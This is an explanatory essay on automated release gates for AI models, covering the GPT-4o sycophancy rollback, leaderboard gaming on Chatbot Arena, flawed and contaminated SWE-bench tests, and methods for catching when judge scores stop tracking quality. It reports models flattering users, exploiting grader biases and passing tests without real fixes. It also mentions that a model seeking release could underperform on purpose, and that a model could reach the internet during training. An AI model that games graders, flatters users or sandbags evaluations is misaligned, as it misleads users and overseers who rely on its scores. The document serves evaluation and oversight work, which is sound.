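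OpenAI tested the update with automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also spent time talking to it. Safety evaluations, which could block a release, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

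The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's tone and style felt slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh good results against a few testers' unease. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

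The software developer Willison (2025) concluded that the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the human testers. That seems fair, but the automated evaluations may not have been decisive, since OpenAI attributes the launch to users' reactions.

The A/B test was also not fully independent of the training. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and the A/B test included the same kind of ratings among its measures. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, training on their ratings makes a model more agreeable, and their approval then improves its test results. A promotion gate has the same weakness if one judge supplies both the feedback for revisions and the final pass rate.

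According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on user ratings. If user ratings make up 15% of the total reward and the main signal makes up the rest, flattery loses 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 and gains 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, so training discourages it. If user ratings make up 30%, flattery loses 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and gains 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so training encourages it. Starting from zero, two changes that each added 15 percentage points to the weight of user ratings would both look harmless in separate tests, but together they would encourage flattery.

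Those numbers are invented. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI's statements include no reward weights, evaluation scores, or experiment that removed one change at a time.

OpenAI noticed the problem by watching how people used the model over the weekend after the release. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started a full rollback that took about a day. It then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to sometimes let volunteers try a version before its release.

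OpenAI has since published Model Spec Evals, a test suite that measures how well models follow the company's written principles for their behaviour. Such a suite can catch the faults its designers thought of. The testers' unease was valuable in April 2025 because nobody had yet written a test for what bothered them.

The case is indirect evidence about automated judges because people made the decision, they used several measures, and the faulty reward signal came from human ratings. The conflict between good scores and a vague objection applies most directly to a promotion gate. An automated gate would also have promoted the update, and the testers' objection would have had no effect unless someone had given them a veto.

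### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, people ask a question, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. On the scale that the site uses,

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400)).

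A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the votes, leaving ties aside.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta, ten from Google, one from the smaller company Reka and none from academic labs. All 27 of Meta's appeared in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. Meta had 16 more on the site's separate vision leaderboard, for a total of 43.

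Publishing only the best of several scores produces the winner's curse described earlier. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but report its size inconsistently. In one place they put the gain at about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another at about 50 points from testing 20.

Their experiments on the live site are easier to interpret. They submitted the same vision model twice under different names, and it scored 1069 and 1052. Four other models ranked between the two copies. The 95% confidence interval around each score extended about 21 points either way, so a 17-point difference is ordinary noise. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. That is enough to move a model several places where scores are close, but it would raise the model's expected share of votes against an equal opponent only from 50% to about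 53%.

They also submitted two different versions of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some luck as well as a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions.

The Arena's operators publicly disputed the paper. They argued that its simulation was flawed because the highest-scoring of several versions may really be better, not just luckier. They also said that they publish a score only for a model that its provider releases, so a company can't just report the highest score it saw during testing.

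When versions really differ, choosing the highest scorer usually picks a better one by the voters' standard. But the experiment with identical copies shows that part of a winning score can be luck. Publishing scores only for released models doesn't remove that part unless the published score comes from new votes. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of other companies' private versions, so they couldn't measure how much Meta or Google had gained.

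Private testing also gives developers more data, because each version on the site collects users' questions. When Singh and colleagues ran three versions instead of one, their share of the site's questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data over the period, while 83 models with openly available weights together received less than a third.

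The researchers trained models on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to similar questions. Raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but had limited benefit for other tasks. The model may have learned to answer the kinds of questions Arena users ask, which is a real but narrow improvement, or it may have learned a style that suits the judge. Either way, a team that looked only at ArenaHard would overestimate the model's general improvement.

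Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard. They say the study began when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its rivals. Their claims of unfairness therefore call for some caution, but this matters little for the experiment with identical copies, which anyone with access to the site could repeat. The researchers recommend publishing the score of every version tested and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at once. A team with an internal gate could do much the same by recording every candidate it scores, including the ones it rejects.

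### The Llama 4 episode

When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for its Maverick model, enough for second place. The announcement described the ranked model as an experimental chat version. The downloadable version of Maverick was different, and it ranked 32nd when the leaderboard's operators added it.

The Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version had been customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta's reading of their policy did not match what they expected from providers. They updated their rules in response. Singh and colleagues point out that the Arena had not guaranteed that the version on its leaderboard was the one the public could use.

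A drop from second place to 32nd is much larger than voting noise can explain, so the winner's curse played at most a small part in it. Voters probably did prefer the experimental version, but it may not have been a better assistant, because people who compare two answers for a minute may reward friendliness, length or formatting more than accuracy. The drop shows that the advertised score didn't apply to the downloadable version, but it doesn't show that the downloadable version was bad.

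All the graders were people, so the episode is weak evidence about the errors of automated judges. But a promotion pipeline can have the same fault if a team tunes one configuration for the judge and ships another. A score supports releasing only the version tested, with its own weights, prompt and settings, so even a perfect judge would have evaluated the wrong system. An internal pipeline can prevent this fairly easily by storing an identifier for the exact version tested and refusing to deploy anything else.

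### When the grader is a set of software tests

SWE-bench Verified is closer to a real gate because its grader is automatic and returns only pass or fail. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a problem that users reported in an open-source Python project. The model reads the report and changes the code to fix the problem. The grader then runs tests that the old code fails, to check that the change works, and tests that the old code passes, to check that nothing else broke. The model doesn't see the tests, and persuasive wording can't affect their results.

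In an open-source project, however, a patch also needs the approval of a maintainer, one of the people who look after the code. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how often maintainers would accept patches that pass the benchmark's tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging accepts it into the project.) Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. Without knowing who or what had written each patch, the maintainers said whether they would merge it or ask for changes.

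People also disagree about code, so METR mixed in 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would count as 50% of the human level. After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points.

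By these figures, the maintainers would have merged about 37% of the patches that passed the tests, or about 55% after the adjustment. If their approval is used as the measure of true quality, a smaller share of passes are good here than for any version of the imaginary support assistant in the first section's table.

The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, so the 50% in the example could be anything from about 43% to 63%. METR's confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty. The gap is too large for this uncertainty to explain, but its exact size isn't well established.

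The maintainers' reasons show which kinds of improvement the tests could detect:

- From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the number of patches that passed rose from 30 to 51 out of 95. The maintainers approved many more patches, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem.
- From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number that passed rose to 60, but approvals hardly increased. Most of the new passes solved the problem with code that the maintainers considered poor.
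- From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number that passed rose only to 63, while the quality of the code improved.

In the last comparison, the tests missed most of a real improvement. A gate that required a clear gain on the benchmark would have rejected Claude Sonnet 4.5, because a difference of three tasks in 95 is well within chance. A score can therefore overstate or understate quality. Rejecting better versions also does harm, although people are unlikely to complain about a version that was never released.

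The study establishes that passing the tests overstated usefulness, but it offers much weaker evidence that the gap grew over time. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best when released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. These results don't establish that years of competition on the benchmark made the overstatement worse.

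METR also cautions that the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect, because they had a single attempt, while human developers normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. Some of the objections, such as complaints that a patch ignored a project's style rules, might disappear with a better prompt. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later models may do better.

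### Faults in the tests themselves

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty tasks from an earlier benchmark. By February 2026 it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and it explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

One reason was that many tests rejected correct work. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the task never mentioned. For example, one required a function named "get_annotation", so a patch that solved the problem under any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

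These percentages cover only the hard tasks. If all the other tasks were sound, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%, were flawed. A model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would then score about 84%. The best reported score had already reached 80.9%, so scores could rise only about 3 more points without including passes on flawed tasks.

The other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the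 parameter from the software's later release notes.

This is like the planted contract case described earlier, which no honest analysis could pass. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score rose over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. This doesn't mean contamination caused the rise, because models before GPT-5.2 may also have solved some of these tasks.

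OpenAI's audit and METR's study measured different things, although their results seem to conflict. The audit counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted actual rejected patches that a maintainer would have accepted. METR's maintainers found such a patch for only one of 27 tasks. Even when a task's tests are faulty, the patch they reject may be wrong. METR's sample is also small, and its result is compatible with a rate of up to about 19%.

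When OpenAI dropped the benchmark, it recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro. Within eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, reported in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found that about 30% of these tasks were also broken. The audit's reviewing agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers identified 249.

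The best model's pass rate of 80.3% means it solved about 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 tasks sound. It must therefore have passed at least 105 broken tasks, or at least 56 by the agents' count. Some of these may have had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass, which the engineers named as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. Readers can't distinguish these passes from deserved ones by the score alone. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, remarks that the field has a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful benchmarks, and the short life of SWE-Bench Pro fits that view.

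OpenAI says that such scores inform its deployment and safety decisions, which is why it audits them. But there seems to be no public case of a lab choosing between two versions because one had passed more SWE-bench tasks. The benchmark therefore shows how an automated pass/fail grader can mislead, but not what happens when its results determine which version is released.

### What labs publish about release decisions

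OpenAI's published procedures give people the final decision on dangerous capabilities. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers risks such as cyberattacks, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the two documents the advisory group works from, one on whether the model has crossed a risk threshold and one on whether the safeguards work.

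Unlike a promotion gate, these thresholds make release harder when a model scores high. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that additional evaluations helped convince it in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks, so the model needed stronger safeguards. Optimisation pressure would here favour a test that understates ability, since a developer in a hurry would benefit from weak testing and a model seeking release would benefit from doing badly.

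Other documents describe checks at several stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, use by staff and release to the public, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), one of its rules stops a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. That rule concerns containment rather than quality, and a false alarm only delays training.

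OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. Unlike the GPT-4o update, this model caused trouble while only a limited group was using it. A team with a promotion gate could likewise give each promoted version to its own staff first.

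OpenAI has also raised the possibility that a grader's errors change from one model version to the next. It checked GPT-5.5's behaviour on conversations that resembled ordinary use. According to *GPT 5.5 The System Card*, a commentary on the company's safety report, the new model more often pretended to be human and gave overconfident answers, but it much less often invented tool results or presented partial answers as complete. OpenAI suggested that the check may have seemed to show worse behaviour in some areas because it wrongly flagged the new model more often than the old one.

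That is possible, for the reasons given in the first section, but it is also a convenient explanation for a company about to release a model. The commentary argues that until someone has investigated the flaws in such a test, the developer should assume the worst. Measuring the test's error rates separately for each model, as recommended earlier for judges, would show whether the explanation is correct. That comparison would be just as necessary if the scores had improved, although a team would have less incentive to make it.

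Evaluations can also change after a release. OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations in September 2026 and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions, according to the change log in the model's safety report. Keeping such a log is good practice, because a later model's score is comparable with Astra's only if both were tested on the same version.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and use, and audits that actively look for faults, and it discusses where each falls short. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run based on reinforcement learning. The company says it is still working towards full safety cases, which are complete arguments from evidence like those used in aviation.

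No major lab appears to have published the full history of a promotion gate for even one model. That history would include the judge and its threshold, the number of candidates that failed before one passed, the judge's error rates on both the winner and the version it replaced, and some independent measure of quality after release. The nearest substitutes are the company case studies described earlier, such as Wahi's account of prompt optimisation and the report from Nubank, both of which come from people who worked on the systems.

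Because of this gap, no one can say how often automated gates promote the wrong version. Failures that users notice become public, but a version slightly worse than its predecessor may never attract attention, and a gate that works well will not. Outside access could change this. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. It is not yet clear whether they will also look at how automated grades are used to choose between ordinary product versions.

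## How can a team tell that score and quality have parted?

The pass rate can rise because a candidate got better, because it only learned to score well with the judge, or because the judge started passing outputs it used to fail. The pass rate alone can't show which of these happened. The easiest evidence to gather comes from outputs the team has already stored, and the hardest comes from human graders and customers.

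### Checking whether the judge has changed

A team should check that the judge hasn't changed before suspecting the candidate. Companies update the language models they host, and engineers tidy up the judge's prompt. Either change can shift every score.

*Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, from the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, reports an extreme case. Three versions of a ChatGPT judge scored the same eight stored outputs from Google's Gemini, and the average scores were 0, 8 and 10 out of 10, respectively. The first version marked all eight outputs as breaking the required format, and the other two marked none. Eight outputs are too few to show how common such jumps are, but the result is a good reason not to plot scores from different versions on one chart. The paper recommends keeping both the judge and its prompt at fixed versions, and never pooling scores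 across versions.

Rescoring stored outputs with the current judge shows how much of a score change comes from the judge rather than the assistant. Suppose the incumbent's answers had a pass rate of 0.62 in March, and the same answers have a pass rate of 0.70 with today's judge. The judge has become eight points more lenient. If the candidate's pass rate is 0.76 today, its gain over the incumbent is six points, not the fourteen implied by the March score. The check requires running the judge once more over 200 stored answers, or a few times if its verdicts vary between runs.

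Rescoring the incumbent's old answers can't show that an unchanged judge is wrongly passing a larger share of the candidate's bad answers. In the running example, the judge's false-pass rate rose from 0.20 to 0.55 because the answers changed, so the incumbent's old answers would still pass at 0.62.

A team can also use a fixed version only until its provider withdraws it. The team may then want to convert its old scores to the new judge's scale. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* tested this with 40 items that both versions of a judge had scored. The conversion modestly improved predictions for the Qwen family of judges but worsened them for the Gemma family, because the 40 items differed too much from the rest. It is safer to rescore all the stored outputs with the new judge and set the gate's threshold again.

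One benefit of changing judges is that it can expose gains that came from the old judge's quirks. According to the paper, repeated revision against a fixed judge can exploit quirks that the judge's next version doesn't share. If the candidate's stored answers beat the incumbent's by 14 points under the old judge but by only two under the new one, most of the gain probably depended on the old judge, unless the new one is worse at telling answers apart.

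Google published guidance on auditing judges in October 2026, which Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, describes. It has three parts:

- Stability. Give the judge the same output several times and measure how much its scores vary. Large swings suggest an ambiguous rubric.
- Agreement with experts. Compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.
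- Several judges. Have separate judges score separate criteria, or run at least two models on the same output and watch for growing disagreement.

The stability check is worth doing, but it can't detect a divergence between score and quality, since a judge that passes every answer is perfectly stable. Measuring the judge's agreement with expert human graders can reveal one, if the team repeats the measurement for each candidate. The support desk's judge has a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 with these graders on the incumbent's answers, but 0.38 on the persuasive candidate's. A team that measured agreement only once, before optimising, would miss this drop.

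### Signals from the model and its training log

Two of the training studies described earlier also tested ways to detect a divergence without human labels or a second judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues use the model in training as its own standard of comparison. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable the model finds each answer, first with the rubric in view and again with only the question. The self-internalisation gap is

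gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric).

The gap is normally negative because the model wrote these answers while it could see the rubric. At −0.3, each token (a word or piece of one) is on average about 26% less likely without the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the model's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when it can see the rubric. If training starts to reward tricks that the model wouldn't use when asked to satisfy the rubric, the gap should stop shrinking.

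That is roughly what happened in the four main runs, where the gap's correlation with the reference panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. When the training judge was weak, the gap came closest to zero around the middle of training and then levelled off or widened. With the strong judge, it kept closing until the end. The gap's best point was always within 100 training steps of the panel's. Runs with larger models showed the same pattern.

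The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that rise quickly and then flatten will correlate strongly. The timing of the peak is better evidence. A margin of a hundred steps is wide in runs of about 450, but being off by that much would have made little difference to the panel's score here. In the medical run with the weak judge, that score was between 0.360 and 0.379 at every checkpoint in the earlier table from step 200 onwards.

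A team can calculate the gap from 3,000 answers per checkpoint and the model's own probabilities for them, without an outside grader, whereas the exploitation rate requires three frontier models to grade every answer. But many hosted models don't provide the probabilities needed for the gap, and a team that edits only prompts would have to adapt the method, which the study didn't test. The gap also relies on the rubric being correct, so it can't show that the rubric's criteria are wrong.

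Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training log. It has access to each question, the model's answer, the training step, the score and the rubric, but not to the clean reward or the planted bias. The agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the model is exploiting, counts how often that feature appears, and searches for the step at which it began to spread. The researchers compared it with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, and with a simple monitor that read the model's reasoning at 16 fixed points. The table gives each detector's total error in training steps over six runs. The second error column counts only the distance outside the range of plausible starting points.

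| Detector | Runs missed | Total error | Error outside plausible range | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent (Qwen3.5-plus) | 0 | 120 | 11 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code (Qwen3.5-plus) | 0 | 198 | 80 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet) | 0 | 269 | 86 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code (Opus) | 0 | 274 | 224 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code (Haiku) | 0 | 420 | 329 | $0.46 |
| Fixed monitor | 3 | 217 in three runs | 172 in three runs | $0.003 |

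The first two rows use the same language model, so the agent's search procedure seems to matter. Of its 120 steps of error, 82 came from the layout bias, which spread so gradually that its plausible range covers more than 140 steps.

All six runs contained exploitation, so the study didn't measure how often the agent would flag a healthy run. This gap is serious because a detector that flagged every run would also have caught all six. The two settings in which the model never exploited the planted bias would have been a natural test of this. Cases where exploitation was dated too early give a partial idea of the risk of false alarms. Claude Code with Haiku dated one case to step 158, when exploitation began at about step 460, and with Opus it dated another to step 121 instead of 301. The log-reading agent was never more than six steps early.

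The agent was less reliable at identifying causes. It dated the warm-closing bias correctly but described it as padding. A team acting on that diagnosis might shorten the answers and leave the closing in place. The tests were also fairly easy, because each run had one large planted bias with a visible pattern and the agent read the whole log after training had finished.

A team can do a simple version of this by hand. If the share of support replies that end with a confirmation rises from 15% to 90% over ten versions, someone should read those replies and check whether the problems were solved. Counting a phrase is easy, but a useful habit spreads in the same way as a harmful one, so the count only helps the team choose which replies to read.

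### A second judge and matched answers

A team can have a reference judge grade the same stored answers as the first judge. If the reference judge's scores level off while the first judge's keep rising, as in the training runs described earlier, the team has reason to suspect that score and quality have diverged. A stronger judge may cost too much to run on every answer in a training run, but the team can afford to run it on 200 answers from a candidate that is about to be promoted.

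Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both may miss the same faults. Ahmed, Sahai and Leong, in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs by school pupils. The models recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. Two such judges would both pass many bad answers. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

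If a team suspects that the judge is rewarding presentation, it can compare the two versions only on cases where their answers have similar lengths and formatting. It can also strip headings and closing phrases from both versions' answers and score them again. If the candidate's pass rate is then 0.65 and the incumbent's is 0.61, most of the original 14-point gain came from presentation.

Soumik's *Judging the Judges* shows why the team should test its own judge rather than assume a particular bias. Across five judges, style preference ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of formatted text over plain prose, while the effect of answer order was at most 0.04. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers (by 0.24 to 0.44), Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones (0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

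Matching can also hide a real improvement. If the candidate's answers are longer because they include a step that the incumbent left out, comparing only answers of equal length discards the cases where the candidate improved most. Soumik's judges preferred a complete answer to a truncated one 88 to 100% of the time, so a preference for length partly reflects completeness. Matching controls only for the features that the team thought to match.

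### Auditing with human labels

The methods so far can give a team good reason to suspect that the score no longer tracks quality, but none of them measures true quality. That requires a person to review the work or a check of the outcome, such as whether a refund appears in the payment system.

Graders have to label the candidate's own outputs. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that labels for an older version can't reveal errors that the new version's outputs cause. The audit should use recent enquiries from outside the suite, to also catch candidates that merely fit the suite's cases. Frozen splits and unpassable cases help detect memorisation, but the same judge usually marks them. Graders shouldn't know which version wrote an answer. Their labels shouldn't go back to whoever writes the next candidate, or the audit will become another target.

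Suppose the team wants to notice the false-pass rate rising from 0.20 to 0.35. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the standard approximation for the number of bad answers needed from each version is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal curve for those two probabilities. Here n = 7.85 × 0.3875 / 0.0225, or about 135.

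Only bad answers count towards this number, and finding them requires labelling. If 60% of the answers are good, finding 135 bad ones takes about 340 labels per version. A suite of 200 cases yields only about 80 bad answers per version, so even a team that labelled every answer from both versions would notice the rise only slightly more than half the time.

Sampling passed and failed outputs separately reduces the number of labels needed. Most labels should go to passed outputs, because it is hard to estimate how many of them are bad. Graders still need to label some failed outputs, because the false-pass rate is the share of all bad outputs that passed, and that total includes the ones the judge caught. The table assumes five labels on passed outputs for each label on a failed one, and that the judge has scored a few thousand outputs, so the team knows the pass rate precisely.

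| Share of answers that are good | Labels per version, random sample | Labels per version, mostly passed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 340 | about 190 |
| 90% | about 1,350 | about 1,150 |

For an assistant that is already good, the audit needs many labels either way, because bad answers are rare. Three things can reduce the labelling. If the team already knows the incumbent's false-pass rate precisely, it needs to label only the candidate's answers, and about 160 from a random sample are enough when 60% are good. Larger changes in the rate also take far fewer labels to detect, and a rise from 0.20 to 0.55, as in the running example, takes only about 65 random labels per version. Finally, the team can audit only the candidates that are about to pass the gate.

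At five minutes a label, 190 labels take about 16 hours, which is reasonable for one promotion but not for fifty candidates. RAND found that its best automated grader performed about as well as a small group of non-experts, at a cost several orders of magnitude lower. So it makes sense for the judge to screen candidates and for people to audit the few that pass. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* similarly treats the judge mainly as a way to decide which comparisons to audit.

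A rise in the false-pass rate doesn't show whether the assistant also improved, so graders can label both versions' answers to the same cases. If a quarter of the cases change from good to bad or from bad to good between versions, 200 cases give a margin of error of about seven points on the difference in true quality. That is enough to show that a 14-point rise in the pass rate did not come with an equally large improvement in quality. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of five points, the team would need nearly 780 cases, each with two labels.

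A human grader who reads "your refund is on its way" may accept it, just as the judge did, even if no refund was issued. A reply that both wrongly accept would leave the measured false-pass rate unchanged, so where a payment record exists, checking it is better than getting another opinion.

### Correcting the pass rate with a few labels

The judge can score thousands of outputs and people only a few hundred, so several methods combine the two. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which the first section introduced, solves the pass-rate formula for true quality:

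q = (pass rate − f) / (s − f).

Subtracting f removes the passes that the judge would give even if every answer were bad. Each extra point of quality adds less than a point to the pass rate, and dividing by s − f corrects for this.

As shown earlier, correcting the persuasive candidate's pass rate of 0.76 with the incumbent's error rates gives an estimate of 0.80. Using the candidate's own false-pass rate of 0.55 gives 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.60, the correct value.

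Correcting with the outdated rates is worse than not correcting at all. The raw pass rates suggest a gain of 14 points over the incumbent, and the correction increases it to 20, although the real gain is zero. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* shows that, in general, when the judge favours one version, dividing by s − f magnifies that bias along with any real difference. Reusing the old version's error rates made comparisons worse on every dataset in the study.

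Even with the right rates, dividing by s − f multiplies sampling errors by 1.4 when s − f is 0.70 and by 2.9 when it is 0.35. For the judges that Ahmed and colleagues tested, s − f was below 0.25, so the factor would be more than 4. If the judge passes bad outputs as often as good ones, s − f is zero and the correction can't be computed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes that the judge is better than guessing.

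Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them. Graders label a random sample of the candidate's outputs, and the judge scores all of them. The estimate is

q = share of labelled outputs that are good + λ × (pass rate over all outputs − pass rate in the labelled sample).

Suppose 62% of the labelled answers are good. The judge passes 79% of the labelled answers but only 76% of all the answers, so the labelled sample probably happens to be slightly better than the full set. With λ at 0.46, the estimated share of good answers falls from 62% to about 61%.

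The weight λ determines how much the estimate relies on the judge, with zero meaning not at all. Setting λ to one gives the original form of the method, which takes the judge's overall pass rate and adds the average difference between the labels and the judge's verdicts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a refinement called PPI++, which chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. A biased judge doesn't bias the result as long as the labelled sample is random, because the judge's average error is then the same in the sample as elsewhere.

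The table applies these methods to 2,000 judged answers from the persuasive candidate, 200 of which have human labels. The outdated rates come from 200 labelled answers that the incumbent wrote.

| Method | Estimate of true quality | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 0.76 | 1.0 point |
| Rogan–Gladen, incumbent's error rates | 0.80 | 3.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, candidate's own error rates | 0.60 | 8.4 points |
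| Human labels alone | 0.60 | 3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.60 | 3.2 points |

The two wrong estimates look more precise than the correct Rogan–Gladen estimate, so a narrow confidence interval doesn't show that an estimate is right. The human labels alone also give a more precise estimate than the Rogan–Gladen correction based on them, because the correction uses the labels to estimate the judge's error rates and does not use how many of the labelled answers were good.

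That makes the Rogan–Gladen correction a poor choice for a random sample, but it is useful when the labelled set has an unusual mix, for instance because the team deliberately collected bad answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared it with a method that learns what share of outputs is good at each judge score. The learned method gave confidence intervals nine times narrower. But when bad answers made up 70% of the labelled set and about half of the test set, its estimate was off by 14 points, while the Rogan–Gladen correction's average error stayed below one point. The paper also recommends testing whether a learned relationship still holds for a new model, and withholding the corrected estimate if the relationship fails the test.

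Prediction-powered inference saves fewer labels when the judge is easier to mislead. It matches the precision of human labels alone with 45% fewer labels for the incumbent, but only about 15% fewer for the persuasive candidate. Most promotion decisions compare similar versions. According to *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, the saving also tends to be small in these comparisons, because the judge's verdicts are then a poor guide to which answers really differ in quality.

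### What customers do

An A/B test gives some customers the candidate and others the incumbent. The team can then compare what happened without using a judge, but the result depends on what it counts. Ratings given at the end of a conversation would probably favour the persuasive candidate, because the customer doesn't yet know that the refund won't arrive. The GPT-4o update also did well in its A/B test, even though its testers were uneasy about it.

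The share of customers who contact support again within a week is a better measure for this assistant. Suppose the share is 20% with the incumbent and 22% with the candidate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the team needs about 6,500 customers on each version. At a thousand conversations a day, reaching that number takes 13 days, and the team must wait another week to see whether the last customers contact support again. During the test, half the customers use a version that may be worse. Repeat contacts can mislead as well, because a customer who gives up in frustration doesn't write again.

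Complaints need no experiment and can expose faults nobody thought to test for. But they come from a small, unrepresentative group of customers, and their number also depends on how easy it is to complain. Retention, the share of customers who stay, is closer to what the company ultimately cares about, but it takes months to measure, and prices, competitors and other products also affect it. With weekly promotions, a fall in retention might follow a dozen new versions, and the team could trace it to one of them only if it had kept some customers on an older version throughout.

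## Would a stronger judge, a panel or a better rubric solve the problem?

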